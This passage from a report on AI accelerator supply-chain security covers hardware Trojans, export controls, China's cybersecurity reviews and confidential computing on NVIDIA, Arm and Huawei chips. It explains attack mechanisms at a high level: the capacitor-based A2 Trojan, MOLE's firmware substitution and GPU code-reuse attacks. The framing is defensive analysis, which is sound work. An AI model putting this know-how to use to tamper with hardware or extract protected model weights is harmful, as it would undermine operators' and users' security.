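3. An attacker runs an ordinary program that makes the wire switch unusually often, so that the capacitor fills faster than it leaks.
4. The full capacitor forces one memory cell in the processor to a chosen value. The team chose the cell that records whether a program has the operating system's privileges.

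Normal use does not set off the attack because the wire switches too rarely for charge to build up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the circuit fires when its capacitor holds 100 units of charge, each switch adds 10 units, and 5 units leak away at every step. If the wire switches at every step, the capacitor gains a net 5 units each time and the circuit fires after about 20 steps. If the wire switches only at every third step, the charge leaks away before the next switch and never exceeds 10 units.

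The team built the Trojan into an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. The attack worked, and a varied set of ordinary programs did not trigger it. Communications of the ACM described this as the point at which chip sabotage moved beyond theory. However, the demonstration used a simple processor, and the team controlled the whole design.

Testing a finished chip can't rule out such a circuit, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the operations it could perform. An operation on two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years, and A2 also depends on a long sequence of operations. Yang and colleagues argued in their conference slides that analysis finds small Trojans that are always active, while visual inspection and side-channel measurements find large ones. They designed A2 to be small and almost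 always inactive.

Imaging does better but has limits. An inspector grinds a chip down layer by layer, photographs each layer under an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the design. In 2023 researchers in Bochum, Germany, tried this on four chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, and leading AI accelerators have much smaller features still. The inspector also needs the confidential design files, which a chip's buyer rarely has. Because the process destroys the chip, the buyer can inspect only a sample and has to assume that the factory made the others the same way.

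*On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed building a detector into the processor. This would make an attack like A2 harder. But the factory that makes the processor would also make the detector, and a factory willing to add a Trojan might also disable the detector.

### The shortage and the export controls

The chip shortage of 2020–2022 began without any hostile act. Carmakers cancelled orders when the pandemic closed their factories in early 2020, while people working at home bought more computers. Chip factories gave the spare capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered, carmakers had to wait behind other customers. In 2021 a winter storm stopped chip factories in Texas, and a fire damaged one in Japan that supplied much of the car industry.

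The US Commerce Department surveyed companies and reported in January 2022 that the median buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' supply in 2021. Many of the chips in short supply were cheap, old designs, but carmakers could not finish cars without them.

On 7 October 2022 the United States deliberately interrupted supply to China by requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. An AI chip needed a licence if it had both a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second between chips and a computing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's A100 needed a licence because its transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes a second and it performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations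 a second, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version for China that had a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second and needed no licence. A year later the US dropped the transfer-rate threshold and restricted the A800 too.

The controls also applied to many chips made outside the United States with American technology, so a Chinese buyer could not simply order from a factory in Taiwan. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted their own exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, as Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023) reported. Unlike a shortage, which normally ends when factories catch up with demand, export controls can last indefinitely and stop several suppliers from selling at once.

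### China's Cybersecurity Review Measures

China had already made this risk a formal reason to reject a product. Its Cybersecurity Review Measures apply to operators of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which important sectors depend. The measures cover products and services including high-performance computers, servers, large storage devices and cloud services. A 2019 draft added supply factors, and DigiChina's *Translation* suggested that this might be a direct response to American action against the Chinese company Huawei. The measures took effect in June 2020, and the current version in February 2022.

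Reviewers must consider seven factors under Article 10, as translated by Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*:

1. the risk that someone could use the product to illegally control, disrupt or destroy the infrastructure
2. the harm to the operator's business if supply stopped
3. the product's security, openness and transparency, the diversity of its sources, the reliability of its supply channels, and the risk of interruption for political, diplomatic or trade reasons
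4. the supplier's compliance with Chinese law
5. the risk of theft, leaks, damage or illegal export of important data
6. the risk that a stock-market listing would give foreign governments influence over infrastructure or data
7. any other threat to infrastructure, network or data security

Under Article 6, the operator must also obtain the supplier's promise not to take users' data illegally, control their equipment, or cut off products or necessary support "without reasonable grounds". It is unclear how much the last promise protects the operator if the supplier's own government orders it to stop supplying. An American company could not lawfully ignore an export ban, and would presumably call the ban reasonable grounds.

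An ordinary review can take up to 70 working days: 10 to decide whether a review is necessary, 45 for a complicated preliminary review and 15 for other departments to reply. If the departments disagree, a special procedure adds about 90 more, and the authorities can extend it. Time spent supplying extra documents doesn't count toward these limits.

The Measures do not specify how much weight each factor carries. DigiChina warned that officials could use this "black box" to open or close the market for political reasons. A Chinese official said that the criterion on political interruption was not meant to keep foreign products out, according to the International Bar Association's *China issued cybersecurity review measures to protect supply chain security*. The first prominent use of the Measures against a foreign chip maker made that assurance harder to believe.

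### The decision against Micron

On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, announced a review of products sold in China by Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. Its short notice cited supply-chain security and hidden problems in products without giving details. DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) found no explicit statement in the Measures that regulators could start such a review themselves, but Article 16 seems to allow it if a participating department sees a threat to national security and a central Communist Party commission approves. SESEC's *China’s Cybersecurity Review System* (2025), a report for European standards bodies, distinguishes reviews that operators request from a "reactive audit".

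Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, linked the Micron review to the disruption in chip supply caused by repeated changes in US export rules. Chinese media also accused Micron of lobbying for those rules, an accusation DigiChina reported without checking.

The CAC announced its decision on 21 May, 51 days after the review began. It found "relatively serious" cybersecurity risks, in Bloomberg's (2023) translation, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. The regulator did not name the risks or the products affected, as the South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron’s products in security review, bars some purchases* noted. The US Commerce Department said the claims had "no basis in fact".

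The published criteria could have supported an argument that Micron's supply might be interrupted, since Washington had just shown that it would cut off Chinese buyers and could have ordered Micron to do so. But the CAC did not publish that argument or any evidence of tampering, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was a security assessment, retaliation or both. The decision did not distinguish between products, which suggests that their technical properties were not the main concern.

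Micron risked losing roughly an eighth of its revenue. In its *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), the company said that customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong brought in about a quarter of its revenue, and that about half of this was at risk. Micron had earlier expected to lose a single-digit percentage, according to Reuters.

Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025) cited two people briefed on the matter, who said in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, except for two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad. Micron's *Statement on Data Center Business in China* (2025) confirmed only that the decision had affected this business. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix gained from Micron's absence, as did the Chinese memory makers Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and ChangXin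 Memory Technologies (CXMT).

### American guidance and an American ban

The United States issued guidance on assessing suppliers and a ban on particular chip makers within months of each other. In the guidance, SP 800-161 Rev. 1, published in May 2022, NIST advises organisations to manage supply-chain risk across the whole organisation, in each line of work and in each system. Much of the guidance concerns integrity, such as tracing where components came from, inspecting them and detecting counterfeits. It also covers continuity, through measures such as using several suppliers, keeping spares and identifying substitutes in advance. Assessors may consider foreign ownership or control, among other factors, but the organisation decides what to do about it.

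Section 5949 of the defence act for the 2023 financial year, which became law in December 2022, prohibits agencies from buying products or services that contain chips from YMTC, CXMT or Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chip maker. The US government can add companies it finds to be owned by, controlled by or connected to the government of a country of concern, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*. Suppliers may have to redesign products to replace the banned chips.

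The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027, five years after the act became law. Agencies need not remove equipment they already have, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2024). Officials published a detailed proposal, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), in February 2026 and took comments until April. The proposal allows limited exceptions, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026).

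| | Cybersecurity Review Measures | NIST SP 800-161 Rev. 1 | Section 5949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | Chinese infrastructure operators and regulators | US agencies, and companies that choose to | US agencies and their contractors |
| Main question | Does this purchase threaten national security? | How can the organisation reduce its supply-chain risks? | Does the product contain a listed company's chips? |
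| Interruption of supply | An explicit criterion, including political causes | A risk to reduce with spares and other suppliers | Not part of the test |
| Result | Approval or refusal, possibly without public reasons | The organisation's own plan | A ban with limited exceptions |

The American ban is more predictable than China's review, because a supplier can read the list and has years to prepare. It is also cruder, because an agency must reject a listed company's chip even when the agency has evidence that the chip is sound.

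The officials who drafted the American rule cited the risk of tampering. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that China's wish to dominate the market for basic chips was itself a threat to the US government. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* (2024) observed that complaints about unfair competition were blending with security concerns in this debate.

A ban also removes suppliers, which can be a problem for buyers in a shortage. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) reports that by August 2026 memory was so scarce that Apple, Dell and HP were evaluating CXMT's chips.

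### Assessing continuity step by step

An operator can assess its own exposure to an interruption in four steps.

To map its dependencies, an operator lists what a working server needs and who provides it, then does the same for each provider. Competing server brands may use the same accelerator, and competing accelerators may come from the same factory. The map should include firmware updates, software licences and rented computing power, because a supplier can withdraw these even when the customer already has the machines.

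The most important dependency may be several levels down the supply chain. In testimony to the US Congress, McGuire (2025) called controls on chipmaking equipment the "single most decisive leverage point" America had in its technology competition with China. A Chinese buyer who looked only at the company selling the server would miss the dependency on that equipment.

**Measure the concentration.** The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. If one company has 90% of a market and two others have 5% each, the index is

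HHI = 90² + 5² + 5² = 8,100 + 25 + 25 = 8,150

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, reaches its maximum of 10,000 when there is a single supplier. Three equal suppliers would give a score of about 3,333. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800.

In October 2023, three companies made more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the main working memory of computers, Yuan reported for the news service JW Insights. For simplicity, suppose that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each had 30% and a fourth company had the remaining 10%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding the squares of the percentage shares, would be 2,800. For a buyer forbidden to use Micron, the remaining shares would become about 43%, 43% and 14%, and the index would rise to about 3,880. On these figures, a rule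 meant to protect the buyer's supply would make it more concentrated.

**Compare stocks with replacement time.** Suppose an operator runs 10,000 accelerators, about ten of which fail each week, and keeps 80 spares. Its stock lasts 8 weeks. If testing and approving a substitute takes 52 weeks, then

uncovered time = 52 − 8 = 44 weeks

The operator should count only stock it can use. In mid-2023 Micron held $8.2 billion of inventory, or 168 days' worth, against a target of around 120 days. That is far more than 8 weeks, but a buyer cut off by a ban could not have drawn on Micron's inventory.

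Each possible cause of a supply cut-off needs its own likelihood estimate. For example, an operator might put the yearly chance of a disaster at the factory at 2% and of an export ban at 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%.

Records of past fires and earthquakes can inform the first estimate, but the second is a political judgement. If reasonable analysts put the chance of a ban anywhere between 5% and 30%, the total ranges from about 7% to 31%, and the operator should report that range instead of a single figure. The judgement can also become outdated suddenly. In November 2026 the US began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with some exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

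### What the figures miss

The damage from an interruption would depend on the company, and the 44 weeks do not measure it. During that time, about 440 of the operator's accelerators would fail without a replacement, a 4.4% loss of computing power that it could probably tolerate. But a competitor that had planned to double its fleet that year would be unable to grow, and a company that rented all its computing power could lose all of it on the first day.

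The concentration index is calculated as if companies were independent, even when the same event could stop several of them. Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, are both based in South Korea. Counting countries instead of companies in the DRAM example, with the remaining 10% in a third country, gives shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and raises the index from 2,800 to 4,600. Neither figure includes spare capacity. In the market with shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the two small suppliers would have to increase their output tenfold to replace the large one, which could take years even if their products were perfect substitutes.

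Every customer of the large supplier would be looking for a substitute at the same time. The 52-week figure holds only if the new part is still available when the operator approves it, and others may have bought the whole supply by then. During the 2020–2022 shortage, some buyers turned to unfamiliar brokers, who sometimes sold them counterfeit chips. An operator hurrying to restore its supply may therefore accept parts whose origin it cannot check.

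## Trusted computing reaches AI accelerators, 2022–2026

Photographing the inside of a chip destroys it, so customers need other evidence that an accelerator they plan to use is genuine and runs the right firmware. NVIDIA began to offer such evidence with its Hopper GPUs, announced in 2022, of which the H100 is the best known. Hopper GPUs were also the first on the market to support confidential computing. Academic researchers had worked on confidential computing for GPUs since at least 2018, but they could not modify NVIDIA's closed hardware and had to test one of their main designs by emulation.

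NVIDIA published only an overview of how its system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University worked out much of the rest for the H100 from NVIDIA's patents, the open-source parts of its driver and their own experiments (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026).

### How an H100 starts

An H100 can provide confidential computing only with a server processor that has a TEE. The TEE, either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine. The customer's program and NVIDIA's driver run inside this confidential virtual machine. The link between the processor and the GPU is outside it, and NVIDIA's design assumes that an attacker can read and alter everything that crosses the link.

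Several small controllers inside the GPU handle security and management. They start in this order:

1. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its boot ROM checks its firmware, and on some servers a separate security chip outside the GPU checks it too.
2. NVIDIA's driver places two more firmware programs in ordinary memory, where the operator could alter them. It tells the Foundation Security Processor where to find the first program and supplies its hash and signature.
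3. The Foundation Security Processor copies that program, checks NVIDIA's signature and runs it only if the signature is valid.
4. The program copies the other one into the GPU's memory, checks it, and starts it on the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU.
5. The GPU System Processor starts a controller called SEC2, which decrypts data and checks signed commands.

The GPU checks its own copies of the firmware, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the originals after the check.

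During start-up, the driver and the GPU System Processor also open an authenticated session under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard. They agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, each for a particular kind of traffic. The GPU then turns on a firewall that blocks the operator's normal access to its protected memory and most of its control registers.

### Encrypted buffers

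The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so model weights reach it through a staging buffer in ordinary memory. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a block of weights with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that also produces a short authentication tag that reveals any change to the data. The software writes the encrypted block and the tag to the buffer. A copy engine in the GPU fetches them, checks the tag and decrypts the block inside the GPU's protected memory. The model's answers return by the same route, encrypted with a different key.

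An attacker could still record an encrypted block and send it again later. To prevent this, both ends keep a counter for each channel and use it in the encryption. Suppose the attacker replaces block 12 in the buffer with a recorded copy of block 7. The GPU checks the block's tag with a counter of 12, but the software made that tag with a counter of 7, so the check fails and the GPU rejects the block.

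### How a customer checks the GPU

NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then signs a certificate for this key with its identity key. A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier, a program in the confidential virtual machine, checks the chain against its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

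The verifier then sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU includes in its signed attestation report, as a TPM does (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). The report also holds 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions, checks the signature on them and compares them with those in the report. If they all match, the customer can put the GPU into service.

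Genuine but outdated firmware would match the reference measurements for its version. To block it, NVIDIA would have to revoke those measurements, or the customer would have to require a recent version.

NVIDIA issues the identity keys, reference measurements and revocation data, so the customer relies on NVIDIA at every step. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists dependence on the vendor's keys as a limitation, and notes that the attestation does not show where the machine is.

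### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Large models need several GPUs, and Hopper protected multi-GPU setups poorly. At first, NVIDIA's software let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU. A later mode allowed several but, for speed, left traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. Someone who could tap NVLink could therefore read data that the rest of the system protected.

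The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. In tests by Asad and Grunseid, the encryption slowed copying between four B200 GPUs by 11% to 18%, depending on the method. Very small writes slowed more, taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

NVIDIA also designed Blackwell to read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly, which would make the staging buffers unnecessary. But Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used the buffers on both generations, and that Linux only began to support the new method in February 2026.

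NVIDIA announced its next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in January 2026. It is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection between them. NVIDIA also designed the CPUs, which have their own confidential computing features, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Customers therefore no longer need to trust Intel or AMD for the CPU's TEE, but a leaked NVIDIA key or a flaw in NVIDIA's design could now affect both the CPUs and the GPUs.

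A rack is also harder to attest than a single GPU, because a verifier has to establish that dozens of GPUs, processors and switches are all genuine and belong to the same protected system. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 presented this as a challenge. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

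### What outside researchers could establish

Gu and colleagues tested the H100's firewall by reading its control registers four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned data. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 returned data. The firewall works, but NVIDIA has not documented what the registers that remain readable do, so the team could not tell whether any of them are dangerous.

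The team also examined the memory through which the driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor. The driver encrypts the commands but not the queue information around them. An attacker who controls the host can therefore see when the driver sends commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The time a transfer takes can reveal something about its size. SEC2 does not protect the signals it sends when it finishes wiping memory, so an attacker could tamper with them. The team reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA. They fall far short of letting an attacker read a model's weights.

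The weights themselves pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Its main components are closed-source, and Gu and colleagues rated the security of this route as unknown. Asad and Grunseid tested part of it on a B200. When they moved 8.25 gibibytes of data from the GPU to the processor, they saw the encryption library decrypt 8.44 gibibytes in 17,505 pieces. This is good evidence that the system encrypts bulk data, but it doesn't rule out sensitive data travelling another way.

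Outsiders have trouble establishing even basic facts about the design, such as which controller handles attestation. NVIDIA named the Foundation Security Processor in a talk, but its patents describe SEC2 in that role. Gu and colleagues point out that both controllers are inside the trusted part of the GPU, so the difference doesn't matter to a customer who trusts NVIDIA.

### What the protection costs

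Recent measurements of the performance loss range from almost nothing to more than half. Schambach and colleagues tested an H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested a B200, a Blackwell GPU. Every row of the table except the last is for running a trained model.

| GPUs | Model and workload | Cost in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 128 tokens in and 128 out, batches of 1 to 64 | 35–63% |
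| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, 32 requests at once, ten combinations of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | The same model and workload | 2.8–3.6% |
| Eight B200s | Training models of about 40 billion parameters | 10–13% |

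The encryption itself accounts for little of the cost on a single GPU. Most of it comes from sending commands, because each one has to cross an encrypted channel. On a B200, sending a command took 3.45 microseconds without confidential computing and 15.7 with it, a difference of 12.25. Asad and Grunseid used this figure to explain the slowdown of a real model, Qwen3.5-9B, which was answering eight requests at once. Its software sent about 185 commands for each step, in which the model produced one token per request:

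added time per step = 185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

Without confidential computing, the model produced 1,772 tokens a second, so a step of 8 tokens took 4.51 milliseconds. Adding 2.27 milliseconds brings the step to 6.78 milliseconds, or about 1,180 tokens a second. The measured rate with confidential computing was 1,179.

Software can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling many commands into one. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. On the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for running models, confidential computing also made the GPU wait while each new token travelled back to the CPU. A patch from NVIDIA removed the wait.

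Larger models and batches also help, because the fixed overhead becomes a smaller part of each step. This probably explains much of the high figure for the H200, which ran a small model and whose overhead fell as batches grew. With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that no patch removes. It matters most for long prompts with short answers, where the GPUs exchange a lot of data for each token they produce. With 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14%.

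An operator with up-to-date software can therefore expect a slowdown of a few per cent for most uses, which does not seem prohibitive. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the security protections work.

### Dependence on the processor

The confidential virtual machine holds the data before it reaches the GPU and can fully configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it does not need to attack the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing confidential servers, anchors trust in the processor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report. Researchers have found many flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, and attackers with physical access to a server have additional ways to attack it.

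Administrators could also read a customer's data without breaking any encryption. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a program whose administrators can normally open a command line inside a running virtual machine, even a confidential one. Schambach and colleagues built a system, EnclaveX, that releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and stops administrators from copying the application's memory. They measured no significant slowdown beyond that of ordinary confidential computing.

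### GPU controllers that load firmware unchecked

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in mobile devices, check their firmware less carefully than the H100 does. They contain a controller that schedules work and manages access to memory. The operating system loads the controller's firmware from an ordinary folder, and *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that nothing checks a signature first. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore substitute malicious firmware. The paper describes an earlier attack, MOLE, that did this to copy data from the GPU's protected memory at more than 40 megabytes a second and to falsify an AI model's results.

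Hasan's remedy, FAARM, uses the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm chip. The monitor verifies the maker's signature and the firmware's version, locks the memory that holds the firmware, and only then lets the GPU use it. The lock is important because an attacker could otherwise swap the firmware between the check and its first use. For anti-rollback, Hasan gives this rule:

new version > last accepted version

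Taken literally, this would reject the current firmware the next time the device started, so a real product would also have to accept an equal version.

The check took 1.34 milliseconds on average, but Hasan ran it in an emulation on Google's Colab service, not on a Mali GPU. The result shows that the logic works, but it is weak evidence of speed or security on real hardware. MOLE's lesson for AI servers is that a TEE offers little protection if it trusts a controller whose firmware nobody has verified.

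### What happens after start-up

Boot measurements go out of date on GPUs as they do on CPUs. In 2024 researchers showed that an attacker could overflow a buffer in a GPU program, overwrite a function's return address, and redirect the program to other code already on the GPU. The program's file does not change, so a check at load time does not detect the attack.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect such attacks while they happen. It first maps every legitimate path through a GPU program, then records the path the program actually takes, and a verifier compares the two. GPUs run thousands of threads at once, and recording each one separately would produce far too much data, so WarpGuard makes one record for each group of 32 threads that move through the program together.

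WarpGuard also records which GPU program the processor launches, and from where. For example, an attacker could make a robot launch a model meant for another task instead of its obstacle detector, and that model might report a clear path. Both programs are genuine and behave normally, so the verifier can detect the switch only if it can check the launch against the program expected at that point.

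The team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, reproduced the 2024 attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and WarpGuard detected it. With the prototype, a person still has to search the launch records for switched programs. The prototype is also far too slow for a data centre. Eight AI models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower with coarse tracing, and 15.5 to 120 times slower with detailed tracing. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tracing tools, and the team suggests building tracing hardware into future GPUs.

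### Caliptra, an open root of trust

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 to make the first link in the chain of trust open to inspection. It is a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors, GPUs and drives. According to Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, it produces cryptographic proofs of the protections in place for confidential computing. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) states that the specification, circuit design and firmware are public and that anyone can use or contribute to them. The four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

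Version 2.1 of the circuit design came out in October 2025, and Microsoft reports broad adoption since version 1.0.

With Caliptra, researchers can read the design of the root of trust instead of guessing at it from patents, as Gu and colleagues had to do for the H100. This is a clear improvement, but Caliptra covers only one block of the chip, and the maker can keep the rest secret. A public design also cannot prove that the factory built the circuit faithfully, because a malicious circuit like A2 would not appear in the published files.

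### Ascend-CC, which does not trust the processor

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) requires trust only in the accelerator, not in the server's processor. The team, from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zurich, modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, which Huawei calls a neural processing unit (NPU). The NPU has a root key fused into the chip and accepts only firmware that Huawei has signed.

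A model runs as follows:

1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the NPU.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that carry out the model's operations. The user encrypts the prompt. The server copies all of this to the NPU but cannot read it.
3. When the server orders the model to run, the NPU cuts off the server's access to the memory that holds the model and the prompt.
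4. The NPU checks that the programs are the owner's and that they will run in the right order.
5. It decrypts the weights and the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.
6. It gives the server access to the encrypted answer.

The NPU must cut off access before it decrypts the weights, or the server could copy them. Without the check in step 4, a malicious server could insert a task that copies part of the weights into the answer.

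The protection slowed a small model, GPT-neo-125M, by 0.91% and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters by 0.028%, with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. The slowdown is small partly because the NPU decrypts the weights once and then keeps them in its own memory.

Ascend-CC avoids the flaws in processor TEEs, but it is a research prototype on an old chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, too little to load a 70-billion-parameter model. Dhar and colleagues also left side channels out of their threat model. The customer must still trust Huawei, which makes the chip and signs its firmware.

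### Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to process AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. At first it ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that the service would also run on Google's servers, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The new servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

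Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several protections beyond ordinary confidential computing. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google server in the system and can add entries but not remove them without detection. For components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who stole one vendor's key could not forge the evidence with that key alone. A separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, holds the attested keys.

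Users' devices check all of this automatically and trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple promised to publish all the binaries (the programs in the form the servers run) and to give researchers tools and access to live servers through its bug bounty programme. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple also developed an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines. Outsiders can therefore look for code that stores or leaks requests.

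Users have to take the hardware largely on trust. Publishing Apple's software does not reveal how NVIDIA's closed controllers work, and checking the ledger would not reveal a malicious circuit that was in a server before Apple listed it. Users also depend on Apple not to approve malicious software, though publishing the software gives outsiders a chance to catch it. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during the summer of 2026, so the first requests on Google's servers did not have all of them.

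Apple's system is still the most open of the commercial ones described here. The company's decision to treat confidential computing as one of several layers seems wise given the flaws in processor TEEs.

### Confidential inference at AI companies

AI companies want similar protection for their own services. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles and security risks. Anthropic explains that the aim is to let only servers that can prove they are trustworthy read the data. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of this kind, describes Anthropic's as a high-level design.

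The AI company Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the model runs in a confidential virtual machine, which produces evidence about its hardware and software. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, checks that this evidence is genuine and belongs to the same machine as the encryption key. The customer can inspect the result before sending any data. If someone redirected the customer to an ordinary server, that server could not produce valid evidence for its key.

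The customer must trust Intel's verdict, and if the server uses TDX, Intel made the processor it is judging. The customer also needs a reason to believe that the attested software does not log prompts.

A company that runs an AI service has to do more than switch on confidential computing. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports that the group found no ready-made code for protecting messages all the way from a user's computer to a confidential H100, so it built its own. In the group's prototype, the user's computer creates a new key pair for each session and agrees on a shared key with the protected part of the server. Google Cloud now offers software that encrypts prompts so that only an attested server can read them.

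The same design can protect the weights as well as the prompts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if the weights are readable only inside the protected system, a thief has to defeat the same defences that guard users' requests. It calls this an important step towards SL5, a very demanding security level for AI models.

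## China's requirements for AI chips and their supply, 2024–2026

TC260, the national government committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, included secure boot and chip supply in its safety requirements for chatbots and other generative AI services. The requirements are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), dated 29 February 2024.

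Most of TC260-003 concerns training data and what a model may write. Section 7(e) concerns the computers that providers use to train and run their models. It has two parts:

1. Providers "shall" assess the supply-chain security of the chips, software, tools and computing power, "focusing on the assessment of supply continuity and stability".
2. The chips "should" support hardware-based secure boot, a "trusted boot process" and security verification.

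The first part is mainly about supply continuity, though it uses the term "supply-chain security", and the second is about integrity. TC260 does not define "trusted boot process". Because the phrase is listed beside secure boot, it may mean measured boot, and "security verification" may mean attestation, but a provider could read both terms more loosely.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the document, called the supply assessment a notable addition to the earlier draft. That draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), came out on 11 October and had no requirement for chips. Later that month the United States restricted the A800, NVIDIA's accelerator for the Chinese market. This may have prompted the addition, but TC260 gave no reason for it. The main drafters included a Hong Yanqing,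 presumably the law professor who had linked the Micron review to American export rules.

The Cybersecurity Review Measures apply to critical infrastructure, but TC260-003 applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Even small companies were therefore asked to consider where their computing power came from.

### How the assessment reaches the regulator

TC260-003 is a technical document, not a law, but it matters because of the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments issued in July 2023. Article 17 calls for a security assessment, and SESEC describes TC260-003 as the standard for carrying it out. A provider submits its assessment report when it files its service with the regulator.

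Section 9.1 explains how to produce the report:

1. The provider assesses its service or hires a third party to do so. Every provision in Chapters 5 to 8 gets one of three results: "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable".
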